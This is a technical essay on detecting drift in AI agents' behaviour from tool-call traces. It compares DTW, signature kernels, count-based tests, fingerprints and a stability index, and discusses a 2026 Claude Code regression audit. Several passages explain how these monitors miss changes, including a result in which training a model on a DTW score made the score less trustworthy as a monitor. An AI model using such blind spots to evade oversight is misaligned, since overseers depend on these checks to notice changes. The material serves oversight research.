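Glaser and colleagues note that many kernels on sequences are universal. For GAK on tool names, the MMD is above zero whenever two populations differ, provided that traces have some maximum length and κ is 1 for equal tools and a constant below 1 for different ones. If two populations differ, there is a shortest trace whose frequency differs between them. Stretching never shortens a trace, so no other trace whose frequency differs can stretch into this one. The two populations therefore have different averages in the list of stretched versions that underlies the kernel, which makes the MMD positive.

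So GAK can in principle detect any drift that changes the order, choice or number of tool calls, but not drift that the encoding leaves out. Gretton and colleagues also stress that no test can guarantee good performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions. Detecting a rare or subtle change may therefore take more runs than the agent will ever perform.

### Signature kernels

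The main alternative to GAK is the signature kernel. It treats a trace as a path and describes the path by its signature, an infinite list of numbers arranged in levels. The kernel is the inner product of two signatures. If the path has one coordinate per tool and moves one unit along a tool's coordinate at each call, level 1 holds the total movement along each coordinate, which is the number of calls to each tool. Level 2 records, for each ordered pair of tools, how much of the first tool's use came before the second's, so it separates `R E T` from `R T E`, which have the same counts. Higher levels do the same for longer patterns.

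A path's signature does not depend on how fast the path is traversed. If the path tracks running counts, a repeated call lengthens it and changes the signature. But if the path follows the current step, for example through its embedding, six reads in a row give the same signature as one. The signature also cancels any stretch that the path immediately retraces, so a run that goes from reading to editing and straight back to reading has the same signature as a run that only reads.

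Adding time as an extra coordinate removes both blind spots because time always increases. The operator must choose whether to measure it by step number, clock time, or fraction of the run completed, and each reveals a different kind of delay.

Alden, Horvath and Issa (2025), in *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests*, measured how often MMD with this kernel misses a real difference. The kernel is characteristic on suitably bounded sets of paths, so the test should find any difference given enough data. In their simulations, it often needed a lot of data. They compared random walks with volatilities of 0.2 and 0.3, using 128 of each and adding time as an extra coordinate. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test missed the difference 86% of the time with the unbiased estimate, and 73% of the time when the estimate included each path's similarity to itself.

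This happens because level 1 contributes most to the total but contains only noise, since the walks have the same average. The difference in volatility first appears at level 2, and the terms shrink very quickly from level to level. Multiplying the walks by 3 before the test gave the higher levels more weight and reduced the proportion of missed differences to 6.6% and 2.0%, while false alarms stayed at about 5%.

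The choice of units therefore affects the result, and an operator who records thousands of tokens instead of tokens would be running a different test. A second simulation, with two walks per path and the volatility of each raised by 0.1, shows the effect of sample size. The figures are the share of real differences missed, with self-similarities included:

| Paths in each sample | Original units | Multiplied by 2 |
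|---|---|---|
| 16 | 90.5% | 77.8% |
| 32 | 89.9% | 72.1% |
| 64 | 87.4% | 58.2% |
| 128 | 84.0% | 33.2% |
| 256 | 70.2% | 6.8% |

Alden and colleagues picked cases that were hard for the test, so these rates are a poor guide to its performance in a typical case. But the difficulty came from the test. In the first simulation, comparing the variance of the walks' end points would find the difference more than 99% of the time with the same 128 paths. A kernel test checks for every possible kind of change, so it is less sensitive than a direct measurement when the change is one that an operator could have thought to measure.

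Scaling did not help when two processes had the same mean and variance and differed only in a finer property of their distributions. With 128 paths from each process, the test missed the difference in 94.6% of cases, with or without scaling. Alden and colleagues reduced the miss rate to 28.8% by standardising the paths, pairing each value with the one before it, and applying a Gaussian kernel to the points. Adding scaling to these steps reduced it to 21.0%.

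They recommend choosing such settings on one part of the data and testing on the rest. When they compared the returns of technology and consumer stocks, they used 80% of the data to choose the settings and 20% to test. An operator can do the same only once there are runs from after the suspected change, and would then use most of those runs to tune the test.

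## The case for fixed windows and simple counts

An operator who suspects that a coding agent now reads less before it edits can count the reads, as an audit of Claude Code sessions did in 2026. In the previous section's example, the agent's share of two-read runs rose from 10% to 50%, which lowers its average from 5.6 reads to 4. An ordinary comparison of two averages would detect that drop nine times in ten with about 25 runs from each period. The agent that stopped reproducing bugs went from 1.5 tests per run to 1, so counting tests also catches that change, which a chart of average DTW distances missed.

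Counting takes less computation than alignment. To compare 200 old runs with 200 new ones, each 30 steps long, a counting program reads 12,000 steps, whereas the alignment kernel fills 72 million table cells. Both take seconds at that size, but the work of counting grows in proportion to the number of runs, while aligning every pair grows with the square of that number.

The result is also easy to check. An engineer can understand "reads before an edit fell from 5.6 to 4" with little explanation and open a few runs to see whether it is true. Raw traces are too long to read many of them. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes 3,973 traces, averaging 35,664 lines each, from two coding agents. The tool merged repeated actions and linked each action to the next, which reduced the average trace to a graph of about 35 nodes and 50 links.

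### Testing a difference in counts

The chi-squared test is the standard choice for comparing tool frequencies. It compares the number of calls to each tool in each window with the number expected if both windows had the same frequencies, and adds up (observed − expected)²/expected. If searches make up 25 of 100 calls in the old window and 40 of 100 in the new one, the statistic is 5.1 and the *p*-value is 0.02.

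That *p*-value assumes that calls are independent, but calls within one run depend on each other. A single run in which the agent gets stuck in a loop can add thirty searches. A permutation test that shuffles whole runs between the windows fixes this.

The best evidence on whether counts carry enough information about an agent comes from Zhao, Gao and colleagues' *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026). They had a language model label every step of 27,803 traces, from 80 models and 50 harnesses, by the kind of action it contained. For each trace they then calculated 211 statistics of behaviour, such as how often each kind of action occurs and which kind follows which, and 107 statistics of wording. After correcting for task and harness, they kept a statistic only if it was stable within a task, it ranked models similarly across tasks, and differences between models accounted for at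 least 10% of its remaining variance. Of the 318 statistics, 79 met these criteria, including 31 of the 211 on behaviour.

So simple statistics can distinguish models, but most of the obvious candidates fail, and an operator who picks a few by hand may pick badly. The 10% requirement is also lenient. If a statistic only just meets it, two typical models differ by about half the standard deviation of single traces, and an operator needs about 95 traces from each model to detect that difference nine times in ten. An unannounced update to a model may well change its behaviour less than a switch to another model would.

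### A fingerprint for each run

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines such statistics into a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers for each run. These cover the share of steps that go to each tool and each type of action, the number of steps, how deeply calls nest, how many branches the reasoning has, the length and complexity of the final output, errors and recoveries, and cost. Nine of these quantities are single numbers, which would leave only five places for the shares of all tools and action types. The fingerprint contains almost nothing about the order of steps, apart from whether a success follows an error.

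To compare an old version with a new one, Bhardwaj uses Hotelling's *T*² test, which extends the ordinary *t*-test from one average to several:

$$T^2 = \frac{n_b n_c}{n_b+n_c}\,(\bar f_b-\bar f_c)^\top S^{-1}(\bar f_b-\bar f_c)$$

Here $\bar f_b$ and $\bar f_c$ are the average fingerprints of $n_b$ old and $n_c$ new runs, and *S* is the covariance matrix, which contains how much each number varies between runs and which numbers vary together. Suppose steps and tokens have a correlation of 0.9. If both averages rise by 0.3 standard deviations, the squared distance between the versions (the formula without its first factor) is about 0.09. If steps rise by 0.3 while tokens fall by 0.3, it is 1.8, because runs of the old agent rarely combine more steps with fewer tokens. Separate charts for steps and tokens would show equally small changes in both cases.

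A fingerprint keeps more of each run than a pass or fail does, so it should need fewer runs. Bhardwaj gives this formula for the number:

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{(d+1)(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d+1}{2} \right\rceil$$

In this formula, *d* is the number of dimensions that matter after compression, Δ is the distance between the versions in units of ordinary variation, and the *z* values depend on the permitted rates of false alarms (α) and missed changes (β). With *d* = 5, Δ = 0.5, α = 5% and β = 10%, the formula gives 209 runs. But with the same settings, the formula for a stable agent's test budget gives 5 runs, which Bhardwaj raises to 15–25 for safety. The budget formula multiplies by the agent's variance although Δ already takes it into account, so a stable agent's low variance is counted twice. A textbook power calculation gives a little over 130 runs of each version.

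When a change affects only one of five numbers, testing all five together takes about 57% more runs to detect the change than testing that one alone.

The experiments used small agents for e-commerce, customer support and code generation, with four models. Bhardwaj tried five methods on ten combinations of model and task, 25 times each:

| Method | New runs per check | Average cost | Reported power |
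|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs, pass or fail | 100 | $0.287 | 0 |
| Pass or fail, stopping early | 22 | $0.064 | 0 |
| Stopping early, with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 0.86 |
| The same, with an adaptive budget | 20.3 | $0.058 | 0.86 |
| All techniques, on stored traces | 0 | $0 | 0.94 |

The power figures are hard to interpret. Every agent passed every time, so there was no fall in quality for the pass-or-fail tests to detect. Bhardwaj does not report deliberately changing the agents, and says experiments with injected regressions are still in preparation. Without a known change, 0.86 is only the share of comparisons that raised an alarm. If the runs came from unchanged agents, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 86% of the time. The figures also vary within the report, which elsewhere gives a power of 0.79 for fingerprints and 0.98 for the full system.

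The savings also depend on the setting. Stopping early took exactly 22 runs every time because every run passed, and an agent that sometimes fails would usually need more. The zero in the last row is possible only when traces already exist. As Bhardwaj points out, nobody has traces of a new version before running it, so this saving applies to monitoring in production, where users generate the traces anyway, but not to a test before release.

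### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single score for systems in which several agents work together. The Agent Stability Index averages twelve measures, each rescaled so that 1 means perfectly stable:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning steps, calibration of confidence |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | choice of tools, order of tools, parameter values |
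| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | agreement, messages per handoff, keeping to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | output length, new kinds of error, human interventions |

The index's three tool measures use different statistics. It measures changes in the choice of tools with the chi-squared statistic, which grows with the amount of data. When searches rise from 25% to 40% of calls, the statistic is 5.1 with 100 calls per window and 51 with 1,000, so a busy month could look less stable than a quiet one unless the rescaling corrects for the number of calls. The index compares the order of tools using edit distance, so it is partly an alignment method.

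The operator compares parameter values using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all values, where *p* is a value's share in one window and *q* its share in the other. This can detect an agent that calls the same tools with different settings. But the divergence is infinite if any value appears in the *p* window and not in the *q* window, which happens constantly with file names and search terms, so the operator has to group the values or add a small amount to every count.

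Rath calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Because the index averages twelve measures, it can miss a large change in one of them. The three tool measures share a weight of 0.25, so each counts for about 0.083. If a system starts at 0.94 on every measure and the order of its tool calls then changes so much that this measure drops to zero, the index falls only to 0.86. If two of the three tool measures drop to zero, the index is 0.78, still above the alarm threshold. An operator would do better to watch the twelve measures separately, with stricter thresholds because running twelve tests raises the chance of a false alarm.

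The baseline is also short, consisting of only the first 20 interactions. If each contributed one tool call, the estimated share for a tool with a true share of 25% would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and this error would affect every later window's comparison with the baseline.

In the 847 simulated workflows that Rath reports, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 50.6% in drifted systems compared with 87.3% in stable ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often deployed agents drift.

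### How long a window should be

A window can cover a fixed period, a fixed number of events, or everything up to a marker event, as *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) describes. A release is a natural marker for an agent, but a provider's unannounced update leaves no marker.

If the share of runs ending without a test rises from 10% to 20%, an operator needs about 260 runs in each window to detect the change nine times in ten, with 5% false alarms. With 50 runs per window, the operator would detect it only about three times in ten. But an agent that does 50 runs a day takes more than five days to fill a window of 260, and long windows mix old and new behaviour. One week after the change, the share in a four-week window would be 12.5%.

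*A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021), which covers business process logs, warns that small windows may produce false alarms and large ones may miss changes. Small windows need not produce more false alarms if the threshold allows for their extra noise. *Recursive Governance* simulated a baseline of 500 traces and a production window of 100. A threshold set by splitting the baseline into two halves of 250 did not account for the smaller window's extra noise, and unchanged agents exceeded it about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Setting the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 traces drawn from the baseline fixed the problem.

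Requiring a signal to persist also protects against false alarms. In *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces*, Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2020) slid two adjacent windows along a log, one trace at a time, and ran a chi-squared test at each position. They used 72 artificial logs of loan applications, each with nine known changes. They best balanced missed changes against false alarms when they required the test to stay significant for between a fifth and a third of the window's length. With windows of 50, that is 10 to 17 tests in a row. Rath requires only three windows, which would be a much weaker filter if they also advance one interaction at a time, because all three would share 48 of their 50 interactions.

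Adaptive windows have no fixed length. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes several detectors, including ADWIN, which keeps one growing window and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. ADWIN signals drift when the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold. The threshold is conservative because it holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. With 200 runs in each part and a 5% error setting, the averages have to differ by at least 16 percentage points, so ADWIN would not yet have detected the rise from 10% to 20%.

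### When each run arrived

Most window comparisons use the time of a run only to decide which window it belongs to. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022), in *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection*, call a method "arrival time respecting" if it also uses the timing within each window. Of the seven kinds they compared, only one qualifies. Counts in fixed bins do not, and neither does MMD, the kernel distance between populations. Shuffling last month's runs among themselves leaves both unchanged. (The time here is the date of a run, which has nothing to do with the order of steps inside it.)

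The exception is the Moment Tree, a decision tree trained to predict when an observation arrived. On agent logs, it might give runs with fewer than three reads their own bin because they tend to be recent. Its bins are therefore based on where the data changed, whereas an operator has to choose fixed bins in advance. On weather data, with windows of 150 observations and the best threshold for each method, accuracy was 84% for Moment Trees, 69% for counting each feature separately and 65% for MMD. On most of the other six datasets, several methods did about equally well. All seven datasets were tables of features, so the results may not carry over to traces.

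Hinder and colleagues also prove that some common summaries miss certain changes however much data there is. Counting each feature separately cannot detect a change in which features occur together. Suppose half of an agent's edits are large, and the agent switches from testing only the large ones to testing only the small ones. The shares of large edits and tested edits both stay at 50%. Hotelling's test misses this change too, because the averages have not changed. A count of large, untested edits would rise from zero to half of all edits.

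Compressing the data to its main directions of variation, as Bhardwaj does before the test, has a similar weakness. If an agent never made errors during the baseline period, errors have no variance there and the compression can discard them, so the test may miss the agent's first errors.

The results of these experiments depended on how the method first summarised the data, and little on whether it then used total variation, KL divergence or a similar measure. Operators should therefore probably spend more time choosing what to count than choosing between a chi-squared test and KL divergence.

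### Counting pairs of steps

Outputs and counts can both stay stable while the agent's path changes. The credit agent still approves 73% of applications, but for new reasons, and `R E T` can become `R T E` without changing the counts. *Recursive Governance* tracks embeddings of the agent's written reasoning to address this, but acknowledges that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

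A simpler response is to count adjacent pairs of steps. `R E T` contains the pairs RE and ET, while `R T E` contains RT and TE, so the two runs no longer look the same. Pair counts also reflect repetition, since six reads before an edit contain the pair RR five times and two reads contain it once. Some evidence suggests that pairs are informative about real agents. One of the stable traits that Zhao and colleagues found, called "planful", depends partly on how often a model returns to planning after evaluating something.

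Keeping the pairs is better than condensing them into one number. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses transition entropy, which measures how varied the transitions between kinds of action are. `R E T` and `R T E` each have two equally common transitions, so they have the same entropy and the difference between them is lost again.

Pairs recover only local order. Suppose the agent reads a file between its other steps:

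```
run C:  R E R T R
run D:  R T R E R
```

Runs C and D each contain the pairs RE, ER, RT and TR once, but only run C tests after editing. Counting triples separates them, because E R T occurs only in run C. With two reads in each gap instead of one, the triple counts also match, and a long enough stretch of identical steps will hide the difference from subsequences of any fixed length. The DTW distance between the runs is 2, and it stays 2 however many reads separate the edit from the test.

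Longer patterns also multiply the number of tests. Ten tools give 100 possible pairs and 1,000 triples. Testing 100 pairs at the 5% level produces five false alarms on average when nothing has changed. Dividing the level by 100 prevents those false alarms but slightly more than doubles the number of runs needed to detect a given change.

Merging patterns reduces the number of statistical tests but can discard order that matters. Maaradji and colleagues treat two activities as parallel if each directly follows the other somewhere in the log, so that a harmless change of order does not count as drift. This is sensible for an agent that reads unrelated files. But if some runs edit and then test while others test and then edit, editing and testing also count as parallel, and the operator can no longer see whether the agent tests its final edit.

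For a known risk like this one, the operator can record whether the agent ran any test after its last edit. This gives one yes-or-no value per run, regardless of the number of reads, and a standard statistical test can compare how often the value is "yes" in different windows. This method covers only orderings that somebody thought to check.

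## Whether alignment detects more than simpler comparison

Warping adds detection power if DTW recognises a changed agent from fewer runs than a simpler measure needs, at the same rate of false alarms. A fair test would apply DTW, lockstep comparison, edit distance and counts to the same traces, recorded before and after a known change. No published experiment seems to do all of this, but several do part of it.

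### Reasoning steps and life events

The closest study is by Fang and colleagues, who asked whether the facts an assistant remembers about its user change its reasoning on questions where they shouldn't matter. They collected 422 questions with no single right answer, such as whether it was wrong to ask a neighbour if her children were adopted. A model answered each question twice, once as written and once with a remark about the user before it, such as "I am tall." Another model labelled every reasoning step with the value it relied on, such as "cultural respect and tradition". This turned each answer into a short sequence of symbols, much like a trace of tool names. The DTW score is the distance between the two sequences, with costs of 0 and 1, divided by the length of the longer one.

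As a negative control, Fang and colleagues put text without content, such as "Hi." or a line break, before the question. As a positive control, they used short accounts of major life events, such as the death of a spouse. They also calculated a second score, which averages the normalised edit distance with a measure of how much the label frequencies differ. The table shows how far each score rose above its noise floor.

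| Text before the question | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DTW | Claude Sonnet 4.6, index | Qwen3-4B, DTW | Qwen3-4B, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No content | +11.3% | +9.5% | +2.0% | +1.4% |
| Major life event | +77.8% | +51.1% | +23.2% | +17.8% |

The increases were statistically significant for life events but not for text without content. Across the study's 14 conditions, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.985 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.937 on Qwen3-4B, where 1 means identical rankings.

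A percentage increase depends heavily on the noise floor, so 77.8% and 51.1% don't show that DTW is the more sensitive score. If a change adds 0.2 to both scores, a score that starts at 0.25 rises by 80% and one that starts at 0.4 rises by 50%. How easily one can detect the change depends on the spread of the scores. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, remarks about the user raised DTW by roughly 30–50%, while on Qwen3-4B even life events raised it by only 23%. Measured in standard deviations, however, Fang and colleagues found that the remarks had about the same effect on both models (0.77–0.90 and 0.75–0.98).

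The high correlation shows that an analyst using the simpler index would have drawn the same conclusions from these data. But it is weak evidence about warping in general, because half of the index is edit distance, which is itself a form of alignment. Fang and colleagues did not report results for lockstep comparison or for label frequencies alone.

The sequences may also have been too short for warping to matter. Both examples that Fang and colleagues print have three steps. The remark about the user changes the last label in one example and all three labels in the other, and DTW, edit distance and lockstep comparison all give distances of 1 and 3 respectively. A warping path is fixed at both ends, so in a three-step sequence DTW can avoid a mismatch only at the middle step. Its distance is therefore at most 1 below the lockstep distance, and edit distance always lies between the two.

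The correlation also compares averages over many questions, and the conditions fall into three well-separated groups: no content, remarks about the user, and life events. Any measure that ranks these groups correctly will get a high correlation. Two measures could both get high correlations and still need very different numbers of runs to detect a change.

Warping can't remove some of the noise in this experiment. The labelling model chose the same label 91% of the time when it labelled the same text twice. If its errors are independent, about 24% of three-step answers would get at least one different label on a second pass. DTW counts a changed label as a change of behaviour, unless a neighbouring step happens to have a matching label.

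### DTW as a training reward

Fang and colleagues also tried to reduce the drift. They rewarded small models when the labels of their answers stayed close to those of a reference answer, as measured by DTW, even when an irrelevant remark came before the question. On Qwen3-4B, this reward alone lowered the average DTW score only from 0.242 to 0.239. Adding a reward for correct formatting lowered it to 0.229. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, without any DTW reward, lowered it to 0.204 in the best case.

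A score is also a less trustworthy monitor once a model has been trained on it. On another model, Phi-4-mini, both versions of the reward that included formatting lowered the DTW score, from 0.249 to 0.215 and 0.229, which means the labels moved closer to the reference. But the score was supposed to measure the remark's influence on the reasoning, and human raters found that the share of answers free of that influence fell by 15.4 percentage points.

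### DTW against lockstep on robot movements

Robotics provides a direct comparison between DTW and lockstep. Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, wanted to predict how well a robot-control model would perform without running the robot. They took 6,000 recorded arm movements and found the ten most similar movements to each. They also found the ten recordings whose camera image and instruction the model represented most similarly. The more these two sets overlapped, the higher the model's score. They calculated the scores of twelve models with DTW as the distance between movements, then again in lockstep, for ten lengths of movement. Four of the ten show the pattern:

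| Steps in each movement | Average score, DTW | Average score, lockstep | Correlation with task success, DTW | Correlation with task success, lockstep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0280 | 0.0277 | 0.717 | 0.713 |
| 25 | 0.0342 | 0.0317 | 0.689 | 0.711 |
| 75 | 0.0537 | 0.0442 | 0.647 | 0.663 |
| 220 | 0.0870 | 0.0649 | 0.610 | 0.617 |

DTW was better than lockstep comparison at finding movements that belonged to similar scenes and instructions. At 220 steps, it raised the average score by 34%. Long movements differ more in speed, so this is some evidence that DTW helps by correcting for those differences.

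The correlation with the models' success at real tasks did not improve, though. Lockstep had the higher correlation at seven of the ten lengths and DTW at two, and the two never differed by more than about 0.02. With only twelve models, differences this small are meaningless. The 95% interval for DTW's correlation at seven steps runs from 0.44 to 0.91.

The correlation hardly changed because DTW raised all twelve scores by nearly the same proportion, and multiplying every score by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged. Something similar could happen in monitoring. If DTW reduces both the distances among old runs and the distances between old and new runs by a third, drift is no easier to detect.

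Xie and colleagues ran this comparison to check that their result did not depend on warping, and it is a good test of that. It is weaker evidence about agents that use software tools. Within each comparison, all movements had the same length, and the distances between positions were physical. Xie and colleagues also ranked different models, whereas an operator wants to detect a change in one agent.

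In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) likewise found that lockstep cosine distance, DTW and several other measures gave consistent results. They made tiny changes to the numerical form of a prompt and tracked how a small language model's internal states and sentences diverged. However, they applied DTW within a window that moved along both sequences at the same speed, which prevents large shifts in alignment much as a band does.

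The way the answers diverged may matter more for DTW. Two answers typically stayed identical until the model generated a different token, then separated abruptly. DTW can't remove this difference in content because it only removes differences in pace. An agent's wording can diverge in this way while its tool calls stay the same, so this is a bigger problem for DTW on embeddings than on tool names.

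### Order without warping

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) provides evidence on whether the sequence of steps is informative at all, though it covers detecting individual bad plans rather than drift. Advani used GPT-5 to insert one to three unsuitable steps into good plans, then tested whether detectors could tell 836 corrupted plans from 1,000 good ones. Advani scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad plans found.

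The first attempt averaged the embeddings of all steps into one vector and gave it to three standard outlier detectors. A detector that flagged every plan would score about 0.63. The best of the three scored only slightly above that, at 0.69, and the other two scored below it, at 0.55 and 0.53. Advani argues that averaging dilutes the bad steps. A neural network that read the steps in order scored 0.92.

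This improvement of 0.23 reflects more than the order of steps, because the network was also given the task and learned which plans suit which tasks. Advani trained another model that matched plans with tasks but ignored the order of steps, and it scored about 0.82. More than half of the improvement therefore did not depend on order, and other differences between the models may explain part of the rest.

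The corrupted plans were also fairly easy to recognise by their contents. In one of Advani's examples, the good plan fetches new music releases and then a rock chart, and the corrupted plan also closes the music app and opens a podcast app. Counting the tools is enough to find both additions. In another example, about a phone contract, the corrupted plan ends with two unsuitable steps and also swaps two ordinary ones. The DTW distance between the two plans is 4, and half of it comes from the swap, which isn't the fault.

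Advani did not try DTW, so the experiment can't show whether warping would have helped. The network did worse on long plans, with an F1 score of 0.87 for plans of 11 or more steps and 0.96 for plans of two to five. It also found 86% of 3,802 bad plans from a separate security benchmark, but that collection has no good plans, so the network's false-alarm rate there is unknown. The human study of navigation routes, in which DTW beat a coverage score that ignores order, is better evidence that order matters.

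### When warping would save runs

A small calculation can separate the benefit of order from the benefit of warping. Suppose an agent searches between one and five times, with each number equally likely, then reads, edits and tests. An operator measures the distance of each run from the reference `search read edit test`. The agent then either starts to test before it edits or makes one extra search in every run. The table shows roughly how many runs from before and after the change the operator needs to detect it 90% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate.

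| Method | Tests before editing | One more search |
|---|---|---|
| Count of each tool | cannot detect it | 42 |
| Lockstep | 2,400 | 32 |
| Edit distance | 11 | 42 |
| DTW | 1 | cannot detect it |

DTW ignores the repeated searches, so every old run is at distance 0 and every run with the wrong order is at distance 2, and one new run is enough to detect the change. With edit distance, old runs are between 0 and 4 edits from the reference and the wrong order adds 2, so the operator has to average over several runs to detect it. Lockstep comparison also preserves order, but one extra search puts every later step out of place, so the average distance rises only from 4.4 to 4.6 when the agent changes.

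Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from tolerating a shift, which edit distance also does. Allowing repetition without penalty then reduces the number of runs from 11 to 1, but makes the extra search undetectable.

DTW's advantage is smaller if the unchanged agent already varies in what it does. If the agent tests before editing in 10% of old runs and 30% of new runs, DTW needs about 80 runs from each period to detect the change, and edit distance needs about 340. A record of whether the agent ran a test after its last edit would do as well as DTW.

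These numbers follow from assumptions about the agent. The one that favours DTW is that ordinary runs differ only in how often the agent repeats a step. None of the experiments above measured how much of the variation in real agents comes from differences in repetition.

### Results on general time series

Researchers have compared DTW with lockstep comparison on many labelled time series. The lockstep measure is usually Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. *Uncertainty-DTW for Sequences and Visual Tokens* (2026) gives recent figures for the UCR archive. A nearest-neighbour classifier was right 71.2% of the time with Euclidean distance, 74.2% with DTW, and 78.6% with the soft-DTW divergence, which takes all alignments into account. Using all alignments therefore improved accuracy over DTW by more than DTW improved it over Euclidean distance, which is a point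 in favour of alignment kernels.

The standard deviation of accuracy across datasets was about 17 percentage points, so an average gain of 3 points does not reliably predict the gain on any particular dataset. *A New Lower Bounding Paradigm and Tighter Lower Bounds* (2026) also notes that no elastic measure is consistently best across datasets.

The gains can be much larger when the same activity happens at different speeds. *Uncertainty-DTW for Sequences and Visual Tokens* includes a test that recognises human actions from skeleton movement, given one known example of each action. With 50 training classes, accuracy was 50.9% using Euclidean distance and 67.8% using soft-DTW. This is encouraging for agent monitoring because the test compares sequences of embeddings and has only one reference per action.

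But the paper's tests on photographs suggest some caution. Soft-DTW also beat Euclidean distance at recognising car models from a single example, by 82.6% to 68.3%, although photographs have no variation in pace to correct for. The Euclidean method averaged all parts of the image into one vector, while soft-DTW compared the parts with one another. The gain may therefore come largely from keeping the parts separate. The comparison in *Trajectory Guard* has the same problem.

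DTW does worse when there are no labels, as in the clustering tests by Holder and colleagues. With k-means, five of the nine elastic distances were significantly worse than Euclidean distance, and DTW did not beat it even after tuning. One reason is that k-means represents each group by a point-by-point average, which can blur the features that the alignment matched. Averaging along the warping paths helped, but not enough to beat Euclidean distance. An operator who condensed last month's runs into one average run could have the same problem, so keeping real runs as references is safer.

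### The missing test on production logs

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of DTW with simpler measures on production logs from an agent that changed in a known way. Work on drift in agents mostly uses methods other than DTW. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector for coding agents in production, but it computes its score from the similarity between each user prompt and a few fixed texts, so it ignores the order of the agent's steps. Rath's index uses edit distance for both written reasoning and tool calls, and Bhardwaj's fingerprints largely ignore order.

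*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* comes closer to comparing sequences. It defines the start of drift within a run as the step from which the run no longer matches any valid reference run, position by position. An agent that searches twice would count as having drifted unless one of the references also had two searches. The set of references therefore has to cover variations such as repeated steps, which DTW would handle through alignment.

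Results from other data can't replace a test on production logs, partly because run lengths are so different. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median request led to two tool calls. When two runs have two steps each, DTW and lockstep comparison give the same distance. Warping can matter only when the runs differ in length or have more than two steps. About one request in ten led to 30 or more calls, and any benefit of DTW may come mostly from those requests.

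Another difference is that Fang and colleagues compared two answers to the same question, while users of a deployed agent bring new tasks every day. If runs differ mainly because the tasks differ, removing changes of pace may do little to lower the noise floor. The life events were also meant to have a strong effect, but an update to a model or harness may change behaviour only slightly.

Researchers could directly test whether alignment detects more than simpler measures by taking logs from before and after a documented change, encoding them once, and applying each measure to the same runs. They would set each threshold on earlier runs of the unchanged agent so that all measures had the same false alarm rate, then report how many runs each measure needed to detect the change. SyFI's public pool of coding sessions already has the tool names and timings this test needs, but researchers would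 also need a change whose date and nature they know.

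## The Claude Code regression of 2026 as a test

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse. One team counted the tool calls in its own logs before Anthropic published the dates of three changes it held responsible. This is probably the closest public case to a production agent with known drift, although nobody seems to have applied DTW to the logs.

### The audit

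On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public issue tracker, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The complaint was based on an audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik posted the full text, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had supposedly got worse, analysed the logs and wrote the text, so the figures need more checking than usual.

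| Period | Reads per edit | Reads, share of calls | Edits, share of calls | Edits to files the agent had not recently read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 46.5% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 37.7% | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 31.0% | 15.4% | 33.7% |

The ratio of reads to edits fell from 6.6 to 2.0 mainly because the agent edited more. The share of edits more than doubled, while the share of reads dropped by a third. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in edits accounts for about two thirds of the change. The agent also rewrote whole files in 10.0% of its file changes, up from 4.9%, and users interrupted it 5.9 times per thousand tool calls, up from 0.9.

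The first period, which serves as the baseline, had only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the last period. The first figure is calculated from the 72 edits to unread files, which were 6.2% of all edits in that period. The number of reads per edit also varied widely within the baseline, from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 and then 5.2.

The workload changed as well. In February the team ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project. In March it ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. About a quarter of the requests to the model in March came from subagents, which the main agent starts for jobs such as research and code review. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, an analysis that treats their logs separately will count an edit without a read.

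Duplicate log entries are another possible source of error. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase that Claude wrote, found that Claude Code logs earlier events again each time it compacts a long session to save space. An analyst can use the event identifiers to remove the copies. Vanik's cost table counts deduplicated requests to the model, but the notes on method don't mention deduplicating tool calls.

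### The argument over thinking

The audit attributed the loss of quality to too little thinking, the reasoning that the model generates before it acts. Each block of thinking in the logs has a signature, and in 7,146 blocks where the text was also visible, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971. The audit estimated from the signatures that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. Anthropic stopped showing the thinking text between 5 and 12 March, and the audit's main claim was that quality fell at the same time.

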